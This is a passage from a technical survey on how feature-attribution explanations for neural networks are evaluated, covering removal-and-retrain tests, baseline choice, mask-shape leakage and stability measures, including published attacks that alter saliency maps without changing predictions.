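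An experiment by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, suggests how large the effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network of the same design, trained on images damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was still in the pictures, so accuracy fell to 0.5% mainly because the original network could not handle the damaged images. The comparison is not exact, because the new network may have learned to use evidence that the original one ignored.

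### How the baseline changes the winner

If the strangeness of an altered image affects the model's output, different replacements for the removed pixels should produce different results. *Back to the Baseline* tested this on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and 11 baselines, including random noise, single colours, local averages and images with part of their frequency spectrum removed. Under deletion, the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline. The ranking changed much less under insertion, which starts from the baseline alone and restores the top-ranked pixels first.

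That steadiness is less reassuring than it looks, because a method can do well on insertion by quickly restoring enough of the picture for the network to function. The paper measured how strange each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a stable measure, but in this larger comparison that measure's rankings also depended on the baseline.

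Wickstrøm and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods on handwritten digits depended on how they replaced pixels. Lower scores are better in their test. When they replaced pixels with uniform noise, the gradient came first with 20.23, ahead of Kernel SHAP with 23.94, and layer-wise relevance propagation came last with 25.19. When they blurred the pixels instead, relevance propagation came first with 19.31, ahead of the gradient with 22.96 and Kernel SHAP with 24.87. Both replacements are common in published work, so a researcher could choose the one that favours a preferred method without breaking any convention. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking methods across many settings, which makes this harder, but someone still has to choose the settings.

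*Back to the Baseline* derives a similar disagreement for linear models, so non-linearity is not the only cause. If the evaluator removes a feature by setting it to zero, the best order sorts the features by wᵢxᵢ, as input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion all do. If the evaluator instead adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the feature, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of xᵢ. The best order then depends only on the weights, which are the model's gradient. In a deep network, the evaluator also does not know how much of the change in output is due to the strangeness of the altered input.

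A good baseline would remove information while keeping the image close to the training data. The paper found that existing baselines trade off these goals. Those that lowered the network's class scores most also moved the images furthest from the training data. Most baselines were also not neutral, as the network often predicted a class with confidence when given an image containing only the baseline.

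Replacing the removed feature with realistic content from a generative model does not solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution marks the snow, the evaluator removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the correct attribution fails the test.

The paper proposes its own baseline, an image computed for each network that sets all the activations in the second-to-last layer to zero. This baseline gave a better trade-off than the others. However, the optimisation makes the image neutral as a whole, while a deletion test pastes fragments of it into a photograph. Because the network is non-linear, those fragments may not be neutral.

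### Deleting, replacing and padding words

Text has the same problem. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 86.4% accuracy. They compared three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in output. Marg replaces the word with alternatives that are likely in that position according to BERT, and averages over them. HEDGE scores a group of words by replacing all the others with padding tokens and measuring how strongly the network still predicts the same label.

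| Test | Better score | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete top words, AOPC | Higher | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete top words, AUC | Lower | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace top words, AOPC | Higher | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replace top words, AUC | Lower | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| Pad bottom words, AOPC | Higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Pad bottom words, AUC | Higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

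Each method scores highest when the test alters words in the same way the method does. Ju and colleagues argue that this happens because a removal test is also an attribution method. If the top k% is a single word and the evaluator deletes it, AOPC is exactly the leave-one-out score. The test then measures how closely two attribution methods agree, but evaluators report the result as faithfulness. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank methods.

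Comparing deletion with replacement gives the least confounded evidence here, because the two tests differ only in how they treat the top words. Leave-one-out and Marg swap ranks between the two tests, though the margin under AOPC is small. HEDGE's win is weaker evidence because the padding tests alter the lowest-ranked words instead of the highest-ranked. They therefore measure something closer to sufficiency, and a method could do well on that but poorly on comprehensiveness, whatever replaces the words.

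The circularity argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion. A leave-one-out score accurately records what the network does when a word is missing, so an explanation that predicts the score well has predicted something real. Yeh and colleagues' optimality results support the same reading. The mistake is to treat one kind of removal as a neutral test of all methods. Language models that generate text are harder to evaluate this way, because a removal can change everything the model writes afterwards.

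### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with strange inputs by training a new network on them. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each with the average colour. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy is low, the attribution found pixels that mattered. The team applied the test to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, at five levels of removal, and trained five networks for each combination.

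The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation usually did worse than a random ranking. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, random removal left an accuracy of 63.53% (lower is better), while removal guided by these methods left between 66.75% and 70.38%. An edge detector did better than all three, at 65.94%. According to the paper's text, the three methods did worse than random removal at every level, but its figures show Guided Backpropagation doing slightly better on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed.

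Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, was no better than a random ranking.

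Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the top-ranked pixels and retraining, so that higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. They dismissed this version because it separated the methods poorly, but its ImageNet results are still informative when compared with ROAR's.

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy with the bottom 10% left (ROAR, lower is better) | Accuracy with the top 10% left (higher is better) |
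|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

The gradient-based methods do worse than a random ranking under ROAR and better than one under the reverse test, while VarGrad does the opposite. For integrated gradients, both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels are more useful to a new network than a random tenth. This is odd if the scores rank pixels from most to least important. Later work has proposed the shape of the removed area and the sign of the scores as explanations.

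### Information in the shape of the mask

A retrained network can learn from anything in the altered images, including where pixels are missing. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that these positions are an additional cue. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how strong the cue is on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They trained a network only on masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that had the full images.

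They analyse the problem with mutual information, I(A; B), the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let x′ be the altered image, C its class and M the mask. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side governs how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information that the mask adds once the altered image is known. If the replacement is a fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a perfect attribution selects the object, and removing it leaves a hole whose position reveals the answer to the retrained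 network.

Rong and colleagues' correction makes the removed pixels hard to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The weights are 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are also missing, the software solves for all the missing values together. This made the rankings of explanation methods much more consistent. With fixed-colour filling and retraining, the ranking of eight methods when the most important pixels were removed first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking when the least important were removed first. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61.

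Retraining also mattered much less. When the top-ranked pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore drop retraining and call the result remove and debias (ROAD). ROAD evaluated one method in 33 seconds, while ROAR took over an hour. However, agreement between tests does not prove that either is right. Filling a hole from its surroundings also leaves some of the removed evidence in place, as the generative model does with the snow.

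ROAD also does not correct another effect of mask shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random rankings on photographs of 200 bird species. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was removed as scattered pixels, but only 28% when half was removed as a single random rectangle, although neither ranking uses any information about a network. This failure comes from correlated data rather than non-linearity. Neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of one another, so scattered holes do little damage, while a rectangle can remove a whole bird.

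Blurring an attribution should therefore improve its score, and it usually does. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect for one method on CIFAR-10, where smoothing raised that method's result to the level of Grad-CAM. Yet blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the attribution.

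Song and colleagues prove that an attribution's ROAR score can improve even when all such information is lost. In their example, an image has two independent random pixels, and the label equals the first. The original attribution marks one pixel or the other, depending on the network. If it is replaced with a rule that always marks the first pixel, the marks contain no information about any network. But removing the marked pixel deletes the label from every image, so the rule gets a perfect ROAR score.

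Mask shape may also account for part of VarGrad's success. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods remove scattered pixels. A method that selects a compact region would do well on a test that removes the selected pixels and badly on a test that keeps only those pixels, and VarGrad's two results fit this pattern.

### Negative scores and keep-and-retrain

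Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, find a separate fault in ROAR. The test assumes that removing the features a network uses also removes almost all information about the label. But an attribution describes only what one network uses, and that network may not use every informative feature, especially when some duplicate others. A new network may be able to learn from the features that remain, in which case ROAR would give a correct attribution a poor score.

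Features with negative scores make this worse. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it removes the most negative ones last, although they can be highly informative. Suppose a collection has ten equally common classes, and water appears in 90% of the boat photographs, 60% of the duck photographs and no others. Water is better evidence for a boat than for a duck, so a network may count it in favour of "boat" and against "duck". ROAR then removes the water from the boat photographs and leaves it in the duck photographs. The share of photographs with water that show a duck rises from 40% to 100%. A new network can then use water to identify those ducks, even though the original network counted it against "duck".

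Cai and colleagues' first theorem states more generally that when a feature is evidence for one class but better evidence for another, removing it increases the information it carries about the first class. The proof uses a first-order approximation, and the increase does not occur in every case. In a dataset with three equally common classes, for example, water might appear in every boat photograph, a tenth of the duck photographs and none of the rest. Removing it from the boat photographs then lowers the information that water carries about ducks from 0.13 to 0.05 bits, because the absence of water had been a useful sign of a duck.

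The second theorem explains why even pixels on the object itself can receive negative scores. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum over all classes. Let ξ_y be the amount that a feature adds to the raw score of the correct class y. The feature's effect on the probability of y is negative, even though ξ_y is positive, when

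1 < exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξ_y*)],

where E is an average over the other classes y*, weighted by their probabilities without the feature. For example, suppose that two classes are tied at 50%, and a feature adds 1 to the score of the correct class and 2 to the other. The probability of the correct class falls to 27%. A negative score on the object is then an accurate description of the network, not an error in the attribution. Evaluators can avoid this second problem by explaining the raw score instead of the probability.

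One remedy is to rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. Hooker and colleagues in effect did this when they squared the scores of their basic methods, and the methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. That fits Cai and colleagues' explanation, but the gain was much smaller than the gains from VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, so the sign problem accounts for only part of the ROAR results.

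Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and retrain, a test that Hooker and colleagues had dismissed. They argue that the dismissal was unfair because it relied on comparing methods with signed scores against methods with unsigned ones. An extended version of their paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), reports the accuracies of networks retrained on a tenth of the pixels.

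| Images | Random tenth | Gradient, bottom / top tenth | SmoothGrad, bottom / top tenth | Integrated gradients, bottom / top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6% | 88.9% / 94.4% | 89.3% / 97.3% | 97.0% / 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 74.1% / 72.6% | 84.2% / 83.5% | 79.5% / 83.9% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 60.2% | 62.2% / 60.4% | 65.9% / 62.7% | 60.7% / 72.0% |

All three methods do worse than random under ROAR, where high accuracy for the bottom tenth counts against a method. All three beat random under keep-and-retrain, and integrated gradients comes first on every dataset. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the new test works, since theory favours integrated gradients.

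Judging a test by whether the expected method wins assumes part of what the test should establish. Integrated gradients also use the same baseline as the removal, a match of the kind Ju and colleagues warned about. A mask whose shape reveals the class raises the accuracy of a retrained network, which now counts in the method's favour. For the gradient and SmoothGrad, the bottom tenth of pixels did at least as well as the top tenth on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, so doing better than random does not show that these methods rank the right pixels highest. The extended version suggests reading the two tests together and requiring the top features to be more useful than the bottom ones. Integrated gradients meet this condition on all three collections, though by only two percentage points on MNIST.

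### Testing a different network

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the network being tested is then no longer the one the attribution explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that an ordinary deletion test measures a particular network, while ROAR measures a series of new ones and so indicates which features matter in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network.

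The inference is much weaker when accuracy does not fall. A classifier might recognise horses only by a photographer's watermark. A faithful attribution marks the watermark, and ROAR removes it and trains a new network, which learns to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy stays high, so the attribution fails the test, even though it found the fault that a developer would want to know about.

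Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the same tradeoff in a linear model. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried a signal about the label, while one source of noise affected all of them. They fitted a least-squares model, then removed features, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly if they did not retrain the model, but if they did, it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

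The fitted model does rely on the uninformative features, although Hooker and colleagues read the quick fall in accuracy as a false alarm because the ranking was the worst possible. The model gives these features non-zero weights to subtract the shared noise, so its predictions get worse when they are removed. A retrained model can subtract the noise using the four features that remain. Both results are correct, but the test without retraining measures the model's reliance on the features, while the test with retraining measures what can be learned from the remaining data. The results differ because the features are correlated, so they would differ even if networks were linear.

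Cai and colleagues also offer a compromise that keeps more of the original network. They freeze its hidden layers and retrain only the final layer on images that retain the top-ranked pixels. The final layer turns internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Integrated gradients again came first on all three small collections. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well with a ResNet-50 but were barely distinguishable from random with a Swin Transformer, so the test does not automatically favour them.

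Freezing the hidden layers partly brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because those layers never learned to process images with 90% of the pixels missing. On CIFAR-10, when only the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were kept, a network with a new final layer reached 31.6% accuracy, while a fully retrained network reached 83.9%. Some of the gap exists because the first network received less training, but much of the 83.9% probably reflects what new hidden layers can extract from the pixels, which is not evidence about how the original network used them.

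## Whether similar inputs should get similar explanations

Stability tests change an input much less than removal tests usually do. The change is small enough that the output barely changes, and the tests check whether the explanation also stays nearly the same. They rely on the prediction assumption, which is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning.

### How evaluators measure stability

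Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate. It divides the change in the explanation E by the change in the input and takes the worst case within a radius ε:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x*)‖ / ‖x − x*‖, over all x* with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

Yeh and colleagues use max-sensitivity, which keeps only the numerator of the Lipschitz estimate. Within a radius r, it is at most r times the Lipschitz estimate. They prefer it because the Lipschitz estimate can be infinite for the gradient of a ReLU network, while max-sensitivity is finite whenever the scores are.

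Neither measure has an obvious threshold for a good score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, and only compare methods with one another. Even these comparisons can mislead, because multiplying a model's output by ten makes its gradient ten times less stable on both measures, although the ranking of the features stays the same.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore use percentage changes. They also object that a network can process two nearby inputs differently and still give them the same label, in which case the explanation should change. Their relative stability is

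max ‖(E(x) − E(x*)) / E(x)‖ / D,

where the division by E(x) is feature by feature and x* must receive the same label as x. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. There are three versions of D:

| Measure | D |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | Percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer |
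| Relative output stability | Absolute change in the raw class scores |

A small constant replaces D when D is close to zero.

An explanation that gives every input the same scores is perfectly stable on all these measures, as Yeh and colleagues point out for max-sensitivity, so stability alone cannot show that an explanation is good.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a narrower definition of stability by Gawantka and colleagues, in which an explanation should change little when unimportant features change slightly. This is more reasonable, but an evaluator who already knew which features were unimportant would have little need for the explanation. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) instead calls a selected set of features stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the model's prediction. In one of its examples,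 LIME and SHAP selected much the same parts of an image, but their selections had very different stability rates.

### A correct explanation that fails

The output of f(x₁, x₂) = max(3x₁, 3x₂) depends only on the larger feature, and it is 3 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). At the first point, a slight increase in x₁ raises the output three times as much and a slight increase in x₂ does nothing, so the gradient is (3, 0). At the second point it is (0, 3). Between the two points, the gradient explanation changes by 3√2 and the input by 0.01√2, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 300. The explanation therefore fails any reasonable stability test, even though both gradients are correct.

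Other attribution methods give different results on the same two points, with zero as the baseline.

| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 300 |
| Input times gradient | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 300 |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 300 |
| Occlusion | (0.03, 0) | (0, 0.03) | 3 |
| Shapley values | (1.515, 1.485) | (1.485, 1.515) | 3 |

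Occlusion and Shapley values are 100 times more stable here because they measure the effect of removing a feature. After x₁ is removed, x₂ determines the output, which falls only to 2.97, so it matters little which of the two was slightly larger. The stable methods describe a different property of the function from the less stable ones, but they do not describe the function better.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a general version of this for exact Shapley values. If the output changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs, the Shapley values change by at most 2·d^(1/p)·L times that distance, where d is the number of features and p is the type of norm. In the example, with L = 3 and Euclidean distance, the limit is about 8.5 times the distance. No such guarantee is possible for the gradient, because a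 function can change slowly while its slope jumps.

The relative measures treat the example inconsistently. Relative output stability divides by the change in output, which is zero, so the gradient does about as badly as possible. Relative representation stability can be more lenient. Suppose a network computes the function as 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₂). The first hidden unit goes from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%, while each input changes by about 1%. The same change in the explanation then counts about 70 times less than under relative input stability. Strictly, none of the three measures is defined for this gradient, because a percentage change from a score of zero is undefined.

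### Linear pieces, curvature and depth

The function in the example is linear on each side of the line x₁ = x₂, and its gradient jumps at the line. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear. Their gradient stays constant while the same units are active, and it can jump when a unit switches on or off. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) notes that large networks have many such transitions and that explanations are especially fragile near them.

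Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that high dimensionality makes matters worse. For a smooth function g(w·x), a small change δ in the input changes each feature's gradient by the fraction

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and their vector has Euclidean length 1, that sum is √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. This fits their finding that explanations of CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb than those of ImageNet photographs. But the fraction is the same for every feature, so in this simple model the heat map only becomes brighter or darker as a whole. The ranking of features can change only if the network has several units that respond differently.

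Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the problem geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, the gradient's direction can change a lot between nearby inputs with the same output. In the example, the inputs with output 3 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1, 1), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

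Their theorem limits how far the gradient can turn in a network that uses a smooth version of ReLU, softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)). The larger β is, the closer this curve comes to ReLU. For two points p and p₀ on the surface,

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀).

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, d is the distance along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. The theorem requires that the gradient never gets too close to zero. The distance along a curved surface can be far greater than the straight-line distance, so two images that look the same may be far apart along the surface. Because the result is an upper limit, it shows that a small β guarantees stability, but not that explanations of a sharply curved network must be unstable. For an actual ReLU network, the limit is infinite,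 so it doesn't restrict how much the explanation can change.

Depth also makes the gradients at different inputs less alike. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how strongly the gradients at two inputs correlate in a network with random initial weights. They assume that each input activates half the units in each layer and that a quarter are active for both, as expected if the two inputs activate units independently. The share of active paths common to both inputs then halves with every layer. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline because part of the signal bypasses the units.

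| Network with L layers | Correlation between gradients | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1/2ᴸ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Skip connections | (3/4)ᴸ | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation | about 1/(s√L) | 0.1 for s = 1, 0.7 for s = 0.1 |

Batch normalisation rescales the activations in each layer, and some designs shrink what each layer adds by a factor s. Balduzzi and colleagues checked the pattern on networks with one input and one output, evaluated at 256 points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk, but with 24 layers it looked like pure noise. The gradient of a 50-layer network with skip connections was in between.

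These rates apply only before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as training proceeds. The rates also overstate the problem for very small perturbations, because two nearly identical inputs activate nearly the same units, contrary to the coin-toss assumption. The rates are still a reason to expect steadier gradients from networks with skip connections, but only measurements on trained networks of each architecture can confirm this.

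### What small perturbations did to explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven attribution methods. For each input, an optimiser searched within a radius of 0.1 for the nearby input with the largest Lipschitz ratio. The optimiser had 200 tries, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which need more computation. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, it found nearby inputs with greatly different explanations for every method, and LIME's explanations changed the most. Random noise also changed the LIME and occlusion maps dramatically. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, an almost invisible change lowered a ResNet's probability for the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but produced a very different gradient map.

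LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier on a toy dataset but unstable ones of a two-layer network, which suggests that non-linearity is at least partly responsible for the instability. LIME also draws new random samples each time it runs, so even two explanations of the same input can differ, sometimes in the sign of a score (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024, *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*). Part of LIME's poor result may therefore be sampling noise unrelated to the network.

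*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* tested three explanation methods on simple models and found that the least robust, LIME, was also the most accurate, in that its explanations were closest to the models' own structure. An evaluator who chose a method by its stability would have rejected LIME.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change the explanation of a prediction without changing the predicted label. They used gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to explain the predictions of SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, on 512 ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. An algorithm then changed the pixels of each photograph in up to 300 small steps. One version of the algorithm lowered the scores of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the centre of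 the heat map, and a third moved the scores to a chosen region. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the scores to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack, but the attacks succeeded against all three methods.

Random changes of the same size, 8 units of intensity up or down for each pixel, also had a large effect. For all three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This number exaggerates the effect, because a score that moves to the neighbouring pixel counts as a miss. Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

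Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose the entire heat map. Their algorithm changes an image to minimise

‖E(x*) − target‖² + γ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖²,

where f here stands for all the class outputs and γ sets how strictly they must stay the same. During the search, softplus replaces ReLU, because the second derivative of ReLU is zero almost everywhere and gives the optimiser nothing to follow. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six methods, using VGG-16, a convolutional network. Every method reproduced the target closely. In one case a photograph of a dog received the heat map of a cat. All the predicted classes stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other convolutional networks.

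An attack like this matters to a doctor or a court that relies on heat maps, whatever makes it possible, but it is weak evidence that the methods are unfaithful. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that the gradient correctly describes the network at both inputs, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used a transformation that cannot change how the network reaches its output. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. To make a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate, b₂ = b₁ − w·m, where m is the shift. Both networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit, so the explanation should also stay the same.

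Gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, because they depend on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither. Input times gradient, relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero all failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black image as the baseline, but failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant.

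This failure can occur even in a linear model. For f(x) = 3x and an input of 1, input times gradient gives a score of 3. After the shift, the function is 3x + 3 and the input is 0, so the score is 0. The failure arises because the method measures contributions relative to a baseline of zero, which represents black in the first version of the digits and white in the second. If the evaluator shifts the baseline x′ together with the input x, the difference x − x′ stays the same and integrated gradients passes the test for any shift pattern.

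| Method | Worst small change (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola) | Attack on the ranking (Ghorbani and colleagues) | Attack with a chosen target (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Constant shift (Kindermans and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Affected | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Input times gradient | Affected | – | Failed | Failed |
| Integrated gradients | Affected | Failed, but hardest to attack | Failed | Depends on the baseline |
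| Relevance propagation | Affected | – | Failed | Failed |
| Guided Backpropagation | – | – | Failed | Passed |
| DeepLIFT | – | Failed | – | – |
| LIME | Most affected | – | – | – |
| SHAP, occlusion | Affected | – | – | – |

### When the reasoning changes and the output does not

Stability tests usually require only that two similar inputs receive the same label or a similar output. Ju and colleagues argue that this is a very weak guarantee of similar reasoning, since a binary classifier that reasoned at random would still give both inputs the same label half the time. If the explanations differ, they may accurately reflect a difference in the model's reasoning.

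One test of this assumption used a model whose reasoning is partly visible. Its first stage selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and its second stage classifies the review from those words alone. An algorithm replaced words with synonyms to change the selection as much as possible without changing the predicted label. When it could replace 10% of the words, 31.8% of the reviews had a version in which the model selected none of the original words, even when synonyms counted as the same word. When it could replace 20%, the share rose to 50.5%. Because the second stage sees only the selected words, the model based the same decision on entirely different evidence in these cases.

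The result shows that the prediction assumption can fail often under attack, but because the algorithm searched for the worst case, we can't infer how often the assumption fails for ordinary variations in wording. A model that must discard 80% of its input may also switch between pieces of evidence more easily than one that can use all the words.

Similar inputs can need different explanations even without an attack. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a decision tree and two inputs that differ only in the feature tested at its root. Suppose a lender's tree first tests whether income is above 30,000, then checks existing debts for applicants above that level and savings for those below it. Applicants with incomes of 29,999 and 30,001 may both be refused, the first for lack of savings and the second for too much debt. Giving them similar explanations would mislead at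 least one of them.

Zhou and colleagues still see a use for stability, because explanations that vary slowly are easier to understand, whether or not they are correct. This makes stability less about faithfulness, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, and more about the reader's needs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should be stable depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a model needs to see its reliance on unstable background noise, while a scientist studying the phenomenon being modelled may prefer an explanation that ignores the noise.

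Yeh and colleagues connect the two properties by proving, roughly, that if an explanation changes much faster than the model's output, its infidelity must be high for some nearby input. In the max example, the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) predicts that raising x₂ by 0.1 will have no effect, but the output rises by 0.27 because x₂ becomes the larger feature. The gradient is exact for changes too small to cross the line x₁ = x₂ and poor for larger ones. Instability therefore suggests that an explanation holds only within a small region, which is useful to know even when the explanation is right.

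### Choosing better pairs of inputs

If the problem is that the network treats the two inputs differently, evaluators could look for pairs that it treats alike. Adding random noise to a table of customers can create records that no real customer would have, and a network may behave erratically on them. Vascotto and colleagues therefore look for such pairs by generating perturbed records that resemble the observed data. They expect explanations to be more robust on these records than on ones perturbed with arbitrary noise.

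Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, add a condition on the output. They count x* as similar to x only if

|F_y(x) − F_y(x*)| ≤ δ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ρ,

where F_y is the raw score, or logit, of the predicted class. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of such inputs. They had found that plain noise is a poor source of similar images. In one example, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused about half the images to be misclassified, and noise of up to 0.06 raised the share to 85%.

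To produce better ones, they train a generative adversarial network for each image. One part generates images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from copies of the original. Additional terms in the training objective control the logit and keep the predicted class the same.

Kiourti and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset they used a well-trained network and one whose training they stopped early. On CIFAR-10, for example, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked the methods differently on the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset, which Kiourti and colleagues take as a sign that it measures the method rather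 than the network.

The new definition does not solve the problem in the max example. The two points are very close together and have exactly the same output, so they count as similar for any δ, and OSR still penalises the correct gradient. Like equal labels, similar outputs do not guarantee similar reasoning, although they are less likely to occur by accident. The experiments also used a loose limit, δ = 5, which allows the odds of the predicted class against another class to change by a factor of about 150 if the other class's logit stays fixed. The extra term for the logit, as printed, is smallest when the logit has fallen by δ or more, so it pushes the generated images' scores away from the original's.

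A constant ranking is not strong evidence either. OSR uses absolute distances between explanations, so a method may look unstable on every network just because it produces large scores. Agarwal and colleagues introduced percentage changes to avoid this.

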